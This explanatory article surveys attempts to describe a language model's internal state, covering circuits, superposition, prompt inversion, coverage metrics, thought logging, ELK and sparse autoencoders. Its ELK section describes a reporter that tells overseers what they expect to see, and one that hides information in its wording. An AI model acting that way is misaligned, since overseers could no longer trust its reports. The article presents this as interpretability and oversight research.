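# Describing the entire internal state of a language model

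## What is the internal state of a language model, and who is trying to describe all of it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each entry in its vocabulary comes next. Its internal state is the very large set of intermediate numbers it produces along the way. Anyone with a copy of the model can record all of these numbers exactly, but the recording alone doesn't show what they mean. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the internal state in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) as a long list of numbers "without a clear meaning".

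Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a model's internal state means. Most of its findings concern small parts of a model, such as how it completes one type of sentence or where it represents one concept, but its stated aim is often much larger. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) write that the field aims to specify a network's computation completely, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode.

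### One forward pass

Researchers call a single run from text to probabilities a forward pass. Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of similar layers. To process the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model's software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024), and its tokens average a little under four characters in English text.

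The model then looks up each token in a table and gets back a vector, which in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). If h stands for the residual-stream vector at one position, and one ignores some rescaling, a layer does this:

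h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both steps are additions, so at any depth the residual stream equals the original token vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far. A contribution stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers pass their results to one another through it. The channel is narrow. They calculate that the first half of a 50-layer transformer contains about 100 times as many MLP neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so does the second half.

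Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). A head computes three short vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. It averages the values using those weights and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream. When most of the weight falls on one token, researchers say the head "attends to" that token. A head that attends from the final "to" back to "Mary" can bring information about Mary to the position where the model predicts the next word.

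The MLP works on each position separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, it expands each position's 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to 4,096. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of a model's retrieval of facts to MLPs.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the new position only. It can skip the old positions because it has kept their keys and values in memory, in the attention cache (also known as the KV cache). The earlier text affects the next prediction only through this cache and the identity of the new token.

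### Counting the state

From here on, an activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so reading the residual stream after each layer gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers per token. The model's 32 attention heads in each layer share 8 sets of keys and values to save memory. Each key and value has 128 numbers (4,096 divided by 32), so the key-value cache adds 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 65,536 numbers per token. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists the same head size of 128 for the two larger models in the family, and the same calculation gives the other rows below.

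| Model | Layers × width | Residual-stream values per token | Cached keys and values per token | Both, for a 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 × 4,096 | 131,072 | 65,536 | 197 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 × 8,192 | 655,360 | 163,840 | 819 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 × 16,384 | 2,064,384 | 258,048 | 2.3 billion |

A thousand tokens is a page or two of text. These models accept prompts of up to about 131,000 tokens, and at that length even the smallest model's state contains almost 26 billion numbers.

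The count depends on what one includes. The expanded vectors inside the MLPs would add another 458,752 numbers per token to the 8B row, more than twice as many as the residual stream and cache together. The attention weights would add about half a billion numbers for the 1,000-token prompt, since each of the 1,024 heads has a weight from every token to itself and to each earlier token. But the model computes all of these, as well as the keys and values, from the residual stream, so the totals contain a lot of repetition. The cache still has its own column because later tokens can access earlier ones only through it.

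### State and weights

The numbers in the table do not include weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed, whatever the input. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 8 billion weights. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, but two different prompts produce different activations from the first token where they differ. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) suggest thinking of the weights as implementing an algorithm, and of the activations as what the algorithm transforms, step by step, into an output.

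A full account must eventually cover both the activations and the weights. A perfect description of every activation on one prompt would show what the model represents at each point in that text, but not how one layer's numbers produce the next layer's, or what would happen on a different prompt. Anthropic conceded in 2024, about its own work, that knowing which representations a model has does not tell you how the model uses them. An account of the weights alone would list operations the model can perform without identifying which ones mattered for a particular answer.

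### Features and superposition

Researchers hope to describe the 197 million numbers in terms of larger units that have their own meaning, rather than one by one. These units are usually called features. A feature is a property of the text or task that the model represents, such as "this is French" or "this name has already appeared". Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space in which each activation is a point. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

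The parts that the architecture already provides have turned out to be poor units for describing the internal state. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads do too, and whole layers look too coarse. There is even less reason to inspect individual numbers in the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match, and the model would behave identically with entirely different numbers.

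One explanation for the muddle is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, show that if the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

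- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). We measure a feature by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results. This gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of B and C. The two negative readings are interference, which occurs because three directions share a plane. Neural networks commonly contain a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Applying it here gives readings of exactly 1, 0 and 0, so two numbers have represented three features without error.

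If A and B are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are each 0.5, half their true strength. This activation also points exactly opposite to C, so someone who saw only the activation could not tell "A and B" from "a negative amount of C". If all three are present, the vectors sum to (0, 0), the same activation as when none are. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each is present in one text in twenty, independently of the others, two or more occur together in less than 1% of texts, and a model may well do better by accepting the occasional error than by dropping a feature.

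The 2022 paper showed this tradeoff in small networks that had to pass five features of differing importance through two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, a network kept the two most important and discarded the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a stream of 4,096 numbers could in principle hold far more than 4,096 features.

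The idea is popular, but it isn't certain that large language models work this way. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. It predicts neurons that respond to several things, but other researchers have shown that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons to give every feature its own. The assumption about directions has exceptions too, since some representations seem to be curved or spread over several interacting subspaces. Researchers also haven't agreed on a definition of a feature. This matters to anyone who wants a complete description, because the most common way to describe a state is to list its features.

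### What one circuit explains

A circuit is a small set of connected model parts that produces one particular behaviour. The best-known example in a language model completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends "John gave a drink to". A competent reader would add "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each that OpenAI released in 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how the model does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They called the task indirect object identification and tested the model on 100,000 such sentences, generated from 15 templates. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

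They mainly used a type of intervention, which means changing an activation during a run to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. They ran the model on a sentence, replaced one head's output with that head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank. They worked backwards from the model's output and identified 26 heads that together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

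In rough outline, a few heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" or to the word after it, and write a signal that the name is a repeat, mostly by recording where it first occurred. At the final "to", a second group of heads attends to the second "John" and passes this signal to a third group, the name movers. The signal steers the name movers away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy that name towards the output.

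The team then replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, so that only the circuit's 26 heads could respond to the names in a particular sentence. The score gap kept 87% of its original size, even though the circuit uses only 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and token position.

The circuit is much less than a complete account of even this one behaviour, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. When they disabled all the name movers at once, the score gap fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The 26 heads include eight of these backups, but the team could have missed others. So they ran a harder test, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the most damaging choice found sets of heads for which the two differed by up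 to 87% of the original score gap. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The explanation also omits the MLPs. Disabling all of them after the first layer destroys the ability, and Wang and colleagues left their role to future work.

The circuit did help predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, a sentence that also repeats "Mary" should cause errors. In such sentences, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Even here, the team did not fully understand what the heads were doing. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to the same task to study the ordinary errors of GPT-2 small, which was 79.7% accurate by that study's scoring.

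The 87% is a percentage of the difference between the model's scores for two names at the last position of a sentence built from a template. On average the model gave the correct name a probability of 49%. The rest of the probability went to other tokens, which the circuit was not meant to explain. The circuit also does not cover anything else in the same activations, such as whatever the model represents about the store or the drink.

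Circuits collected one behaviour at a time would probably not add up to a complete description. Some heads in the Mary-and-John circuit belong to a type that researchers already knew for continuing repeated sequences, but here the model uses their output to mark a position. What a part does in one task is therefore an unreliable guide to what it does in the next. Nobody has a list of all the behaviours, either.

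### Who is working on the whole

Four approaches start instead from the full set of activations or weights and aim to describe them as completely as possible. One is to train sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. Another is to turn activations into ordinary prose. Natural language autoencoders do this by training one language model to write a text from which a second can rebuild the activation. A third is to build replacement models, interpretable substitutes that run in place of parts of the original model, to trace how it computed an output. The fourth is to take apart the weights, in the hope of finding simpler pieces whose description would hold for every input.

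No single institution runs these strands of work, and they have no shared target or timetable. The researchers work at AI companies, non-profit groups and universities. The *Open Problems* review, for instance, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, MIT and elsewhere, and it says that its synthesis does not necessarily reflect the views of any one of them. Barez and colleagues list "ambitious interpretability", the pursuit of complete mechanistic understanding, as one of six orientations within the field, and researchers disagree about whether it is worth pursuing.

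Researchers in the four strands also measure success differently. Those who train a dictionary measure how closely it reconstructs the activations, while those who build a replacement model test whether it still produces the original model's outputs. A good score on one test does not guarantee a good score on the other, and there is no common scale for adding up what the four strands have covered so far.

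## What would count as a complete description?

In one sense, a prompt is itself a complete description of the internal state it produces in a model. A forward pass involves no randomness, so anyone with the weights and the prompt can recompute every activation. For Llama 3.1 8B, a 1,000-token prompt takes up about two kilobytes, at 17 bits per token, while the state it produces has 197 million numbers.

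The prompt causes the model's internal state, and it may also be a lossless description of that state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that models almost never lose any of the text, and that the exact text can be recovered from the activations. If they are right, the text and the state determine each other. But the prompt doesn't explain the state. Someone who reads "Is 7,919 prime?" doesn't learn whether the model has worked out the answer by layer 10, or whether it ever will.

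### Recovering the text from the state

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Many parts of a transformer are not injective. The normalisation step in each layer rescales vectors to a standard size, so two vectors that differ only in length come out practically the same. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) concludes that typical language models are not invertible in the strict sense, where inputs can be arbitrary. But prompts are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, up to some maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them. The model represents them as vectors with thousands of dimensions, which leaves a lot of room for different prompts to have different vectors.

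Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any two different prompts give different final vectors at their last token. They assume a transformer with at least one attention head per layer, in which each position's vector depends only on that position and earlier ones. The functions inside it must be real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes each one near every point. The initial weights must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training must use a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

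The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin, like a curve on a sheet of paper, that a random draw has probability zero of landing on it. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in the last token, switching off the layers separates them, because each final vector is then the last token's starting vector plus its position vector. If they differ earlier, setting an attention head to copy the first differing token to the end separates them. This works for every pair, and there are finitely many pairs, so random initial weights almost surely keep all prompts apart. This remains true after training, because a gradient step can stretch or bend the space of weights but almost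 nowhere flattens it, so the weights still have probability zero of landing on the thin set.

The theorem concerns exact real numbers, but computers round. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) points out that it also leaves out some common practices. The paper's version of the proof does not cover clipping or low-precision arithmetic during training or, strictly speaking, ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Von Strauss tested LLaMA-3 and Qwen models on large samples of prompts and found no two prompts with the same last-token vector, either in full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in the deeper layers.

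Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions among about 5 billion pairs of prompts, counting any pair less than 0.000001 apart as a collision. They found none, and the closest pair in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.62 apart. They also found none when they rounded the weights to 4 bits. Samples like these can't rule out a collision somewhere among all possible prompts, but the result looks secure for ordinary text at ordinary precision.

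The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. Suppose the vocabulary is "a", "b" and "c", and the unknown prompt is "ab". The first activation depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries "a", "b" and "c" until the model produces a matching activation, and finds "a". The second activation depends on the first two tokens, so it tries "aa", "ab" and "ac", and finds "ab". The number of trials is at most the prompt length times the vocabulary size, and usually far smaller, because the algorithm uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 small without an error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

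In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran the released code on 100 ten-token prompts and also recovered every one. Their own, slower method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly at first and 97.5% after they let it search longer and check more candidates, so most of its errors came from the search rather than from missing information. Nobody has an efficient way to recover a prompt from the last token's vector alone, although the theorem implies that this vector contains enough information to do so.

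Nikolaou and colleagues conclude, encouragingly for interpretability, that information about the input is present in the activations even when a method fails to find it. But their result also makes finding it less impressive. If the state determines the text, it also determines everything anyone could work out from the text, such as its French translation or whether its number of letters is prime, even if the model has computed neither. Barez and colleagues give a related warning about what researchers can conclude from the presence of information in a network. A useful description has to distinguish what the model has computed from what someone else could compute from the same activations, and show what later layers do with the result.

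### Six tests

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve other practical goals. Rerunning the model on the prompt predicts its behaviour perfectly but requires no such knowledge. Researchers have no standard checklist for deciding whether a description provides more understanding than rerunning the model. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating interpretability claims in general along five dimensions. Six requirements seem to matter for a description that aims to be complete, and the prompt easily meets some of them.

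| Test | Question | Result for the prompt, given the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the state can one rebuild from the description? | All of it |
| Preserved behaviour | Does the model give the same output when the rebuilt state replaces the real one? | Yes, exactly |
| Causal relevance | If one changes a part that the description mentions, does the output change as predicted? | The only parts are the words of the text |
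| Brevity | Is the description much smaller than the state? | Yes, but only for someone who has all 8 billion weights |
| Human readability | Can a person understand from it what the model has computed? | No, although the text itself is readable |
| Validity on new inputs | Does it hold for texts that nobody used to build it? | It contains no general claim to check |

The first two have standard formulas, and both can make a poor description look good.

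### Measuring coverage

The usual measure of coverage is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − h′‖² / E‖h − mean‖²

Here h is an actual activation, h′ is the version rebuilt from the description, and the mean is the average activation. The expression ‖h − h′‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, and E is an average over many tokens. The top of the fraction is the reconstruction error, and the bottom is the error from guessing the average every time. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

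Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which vary independently. The first has a variance of 99. The second is +1 if the answer to a question is yes and −1 if it is no, each half the time, so its variance is 1. A description that gives the first number exactly and leaves out the second has an average squared error of 1, out of a total variance of 100, so its fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.99. But if the later layers read the answer from the second number, anyone relying on this description would have to guess the answer and would be right only half the time. With a description of the second number alone, they would get every answer right, though its FVE would be 0.01.

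Similarly, rare features can have almost no effect on the score. A feature that appears on one token in 10,000, with a strength of 10, adds only about 0.01 to the variance. If the total variance is 100, leaving that feature out of the description would lower the FVE by 0.0001, however much the feature matters on the tokens where it appears. An FVE also usually refers to a single layer. A score of 0.99 at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B would not show how well anyone could describe the other 31 layers.

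### Measuring preserved behaviour

To find out whether the errors matter to the model, researchers can put the rebuilt activation back into it. They first run the model normally and measure its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. Then they run it again with h′ spliced in at one layer in place of h, and let the remaining layers continue from there. In a third run they ablate the activation, for instance by replacing it with zeros, to see how bad things get with no description at all. The result is

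loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_original)

If the original loss is 2.0, the ablated loss 10.0 and the spliced loss 2.4, the description recovers (10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0) = 0.95, or 95%. The damage is larger than this figure suggests, because losses are logarithms. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It rises by about half, from e^2.0 ≈ 7.4 to e^2.4 ≈ 11.0. The spliced model typically gives the correct token about a third less probability than the original model does.

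The 95% score looks good mainly because the ablated model performs so badly, with a perplexity of about 22,000. If the researchers had chosen a milder ablation with a loss of 4.0, the same description would have scored only 80%. A loss-recovered score is therefore hard to interpret without the three losses used to calculate it.

The spliced model could get a perfect score and still rank the other tokens differently from the original model, because the loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Comparing the two models' full lists of probabilities is a stricter test. Splicing at every layer is also harder than splicing at one, because errors from each layer feed into the next.

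### Tests without a formula

Loss recovered scores the whole description, while causal relevance applies to each claim in it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers discusses two reasons for saying that an internal state represents something. The first is information, meaning that the state reliably occurs when the thing is present. The second is use, meaning that the state drives later processing and behaviour that concern the thing. Given the injectivity result, information alone looks like weak evidence that a state represents something.

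Chalmers gives an example of a network that both carries information in its activations and uses it. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, and found they could read from its activations which pieces were on which squares. This information could have been a by-product that the network never used. To test this, they changed an activation that corresponded to a black piece on a square into one that corresponded to a white piece. The network then chose moves that suited the altered board better than the real one.

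A longer description can usually be used to rebuild more of the state, so brevity conflicts with coverage. A list of 100 features for every token and layer of a 1,000-token prompt on Llama 3.1 8B would have 3.2 million entries. A person who read one entry per second without sleeping would need 37 days to finish it, yet the list would still be over 60 times shorter than the state. A description could also be brief because it leaves the reader to work out the state, as the prompt does.

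A readable description can still be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the kind of addition used on a clock face. A person might do this with simple carries, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. Describing the network as carrying digits would have been easy to follow but false. Chalmers allows that some internal states may need new notation, because no sentence in an existing language expresses them well.

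Finally, a description has to work on texts that nobody used to produce it. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at examples that activate it strongly, and the name can be too narrow. Chalmers notes that other bridges can activate the feature Anthropic labeled as the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models. Someone who relied on the label would sometimes be wrong about what the model was representing. A prediction about an unfamiliar case is better evidence. For example, researchers used the Mary-and-John circuit to predict that repeating both names would cause errors.

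Nobody has set passing scores for these tests or decided how to weigh them against each other, and several incompatible descriptions might pass them all. So it may help to start from what people want to do with a description. Two proposals take this approach, and both set demanding standards.

### Thought logging

Chalmers argues that interpretability should aim to identify a system's propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside", and a propositional attitude is a relation to it, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or giving it a probability of 0.5. His central challenge, which he calls thought logging, is to build a system that records all of an AI system's propositional attitudes over time, or as many of the important ones as possible. In his sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning the game, judges with 0.8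 confidence that it will win if it moves its queen to f8, adopts that move as a goal, and makes it.

Such a log would list the model's active features, but also the propositions it represents and its attitude to each. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A model that represents a war could be predicting one, wanting one, or supposing one for the sake of argument, and these would lead to very different behaviour. Chalmers would ideally like the log to include the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it.

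A literally complete log may be impossible. A system that believes Paris is the capital of France arguably also believes that Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese, and one could add alternatives forever. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes active at a given moment, which in a neural network would be in the activations, and leaving out the inactive ones stored in the weights. One could also record just the most significant attitudes, or let people search for those that meet some criterion.

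The main difficulty is that nobody has a complete theory of what makes an internal state a particular belief or goal. Theories based on information do fairly well for perception but less well for abstract concepts like democracy. Theories based on use do better with abstract concepts but often leave several interpretations open. The lack of a complete theory matters in a case Chalmers describes. Researchers altered a middle layer of a language model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given the beginning of a sentence about Rome having a tower, it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A thought log would have to record whether the altered model believed the tower was in Rome, and more accurate measurements of its activations wouldn't settle that.

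The internal state alone may not determine what belongs in the log. Many philosophers think that the content of a belief depends partly on the believer's surroundings. On a planet where a different liquid looked and behaved exactly like water, a person's "water" thoughts would be about that liquid, even if everything in their head were the same as in the head of a person on Earth. If this holds for AI systems, two copies of a model with identical activations could have different beliefs. Chalmers replies that the interpreter could take facts about the environment into account, or settle for contents like "the clear liquid around here", which depend only on the system's internal state. The second option seems good enough for most purposes.

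Some people deny that AI systems have beliefs at all. Chalmers avoids this dispute by allowing "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a goal. Existing methods capture only fragments of a thought log. One of the methods that comes closest, by Feng and colleagues (2024), detects names and countries in a model's activations and then works out which name goes with which country, producing propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". It works for types of proposition the researchers chose in advance, but a thought log would also have to include types nobody expected. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

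### Eliciting latent knowledge

The other proposal asks for truthful answers to questions rather than a full record. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents this as an open problem, usually called ELK.

ARC's example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People approve the actions if the predicted footage looks good. But some actions could let a thief take the diamond and put a fake picture in front of the camera. To predict this footage correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the theft somewhere in its internal state. ARC wants to train another component, the reporter, to read that state and truthfully answer "Is the diamond still there?"

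The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays truthful in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions. On every case that people label correctly, the two give the same answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ only when people would be fooled, which is when a truthful answer matters most. If the labellers make any mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it repeats them.

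According to the injectivity result, the activations determine the prompt. A system trained to describe the activations could therefore, in principle, work out the prompt and write what a sensible reader would expect the model to be thinking. On ordinary prompts, this might be hard to tell apart from a real description of the activations.

Christiano and colleagues try to fix the problem with better training data. One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter could still match these labels by simulating a more thorough human observer, and it would fail once the AI used a trick beyond human understanding. Another idea is to have AI assistants teach people what the predictor has learned, but this could take far more computation than training the predictor did. A third is to search directly for the changes to people's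 model of the world that would most improve their predictions, but the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber".

This last problem, a mismatch between two ways of dividing up the world, is the main difficulty. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, describes it as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The mapping is easy if, for example, the predictor stores what is at every point in space, because one can find the diamond by checking each point. ARC wants a method that works even when nobody knows in advance what the predictor's units are. It limits the problem to straightforward questions with clear answers, so solving it would not require describing everything in the state.

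In the two months after the report came out, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Several proposed rewarding the reporter when a second AI model could use its answers to guess the predictor's activations. Natural language autoencoders use much the same idea. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample that the reporter could hide information in its wording and sentence structure without changing what the answers mean to a person. Restricting the wording or checking that the answers are consistent might remove such codes. But the reporter might then encode the information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, so a text could have an FVE close to 1 and still be false.

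Experiments on language models have had more success than this worst-case analysis might suggest. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the middle layers could usually find the correct answer anyway. Cywiński and Ryd (2025) had a model give hints about a secret word without saying it, and read the word, "dance", from its residual stream. But in both experiments the researchers knew the right answer, and neither tested concepts that are unfamiliar to people. According to *Returning to ARC*, ARC's more recent agenda is to find mechanistic explanations of how networks behave and use them to detect misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

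## How much of the state do dictionaries of features cover?

The largest sparse autoencoder (SAE) that Anthropic described in 2024 covered one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Its dictionary had 34 million entries, each a direction in activation space, and it explained at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations. Larger dictionaries leave less error, but part of the error has barely shrunk as they have grown, and researchers disagree about why.

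### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, each activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set. An SAE is meant to learn those directions from examples. Researchers run the language model on a lot of text, save the activations from one layer, and train the SAE to reconstruct each activation from a limited number of directions. They don't specify the features in advance.

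The first half of the network, the encoder, computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the activation, wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers for entry i, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant vector c:

x′ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

A dictionary has many more entries than the activation has numbers, so copying would be easy if the SAE could use all of them at once. The older way to prevent this is a penalty. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's announcement, trained their SAEs to minimise

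‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where every direction has length 1 and λ sets the price of using an entry. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, dropped the penalty. Their rule, called TopK, keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero.

The three triangle directions from the earlier example can serve as a tiny dictionary. A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the encoder uses the same directions with no constants, and the activation is (2, 0.2). The readings are 2 for A, −0.83 for B and −1.17 for C, and ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero. The decoder returns 2 × A = (2, 0). The squared error is 0.04, which is about 1% of the activation's squared length.

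The penalty makes this slightly worse. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 2 gives a loss of 0.04 + 0.8 = 0.84, but a strength of 1.8 gives a loss of 0.08 + 0.72 = 0.80. Training therefore pushes the strength towards 1.8, although 2 is the better description. Templeton and colleagues believe that this effect, called shrinkage, significantly harms their SAEs. TopK avoids it because it doesn't penalise strengths.

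A simple encoder can also get the strengths of features wrong even when the dictionary is perfect. When A and B are both present at strength 1, the encoder reads each as 0.5, as in the earlier example, so the decoder returns a vector half as long as it should be. Solving for the best combination of entries would give the correct strengths, but takes more computation than one pass through an encoder.

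### Naming the entries

Training gives each dictionary entry a direction but no name. Templeton and colleagues named entries by looking at the 20 texts that activated each one most strongly. If all 20 mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, they called the entry the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" carefully checks some of the names given to dictionary entries. One entry responded to a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python function and to the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, so the paper concludes that it represents errors in code generally. Setting the entry to a high value on correct code made the model continue with an invented error message. Setting it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model give the output that the code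 would have produced without the mistake.

Dictionaries can have millions of entries, too many for people to explain by hand, so researchers use language models. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. In their procedure, one model writes an explanation based on passages that activate the neuron. A second model then uses only that explanation to predict how active the neuron will be on other passages. The explanation scores higher the closer these predictions are to the neuron's actual activity. Templeton and colleagues used the same procedure, with Claude 3 Opus, to compare 100 random dictionary entries with 100 random neurons. The entries scored significantly higher.

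A bad explanation can still get a good score. Gao and colleagues describe a neuron that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" scored highly because the test gave too much weight to catching the neuron's activations and too little to avoiding false alarms. They expect this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose entries are more specific. Templeton and colleagues had trouble checking the opposite, whether an entry is active every time its concept appears, because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of texts about a concept.

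Names also tend to fit an entry's strong activations better than its weak ones. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge entry responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Gao and colleagues reported that many randomly chosen activations of their entries, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) does not measure whether entries are intelligible, so an entry with no intelligible meaning helps the score as much as one with a perfect label. Gao and colleagues tried to measure intelligibility and coverage together on GPT-2 small. They generated simple explanations in the form of token patterns, used these to predict the strength of each entry, and put the resulting activation back into the model. This explained more of the model's behaviour than a weak baseline based on pairs of adjacent tokens.

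### Coverage in 2024

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues trained one on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Both teams found dead entries, which never activated in 10 million tokens.

| Model | Entries | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
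| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The GPT-4 dictionary was about half the size of Anthropic's largest but had more live entries. Gao and colleagues attribute this to initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss that trained dead entries to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

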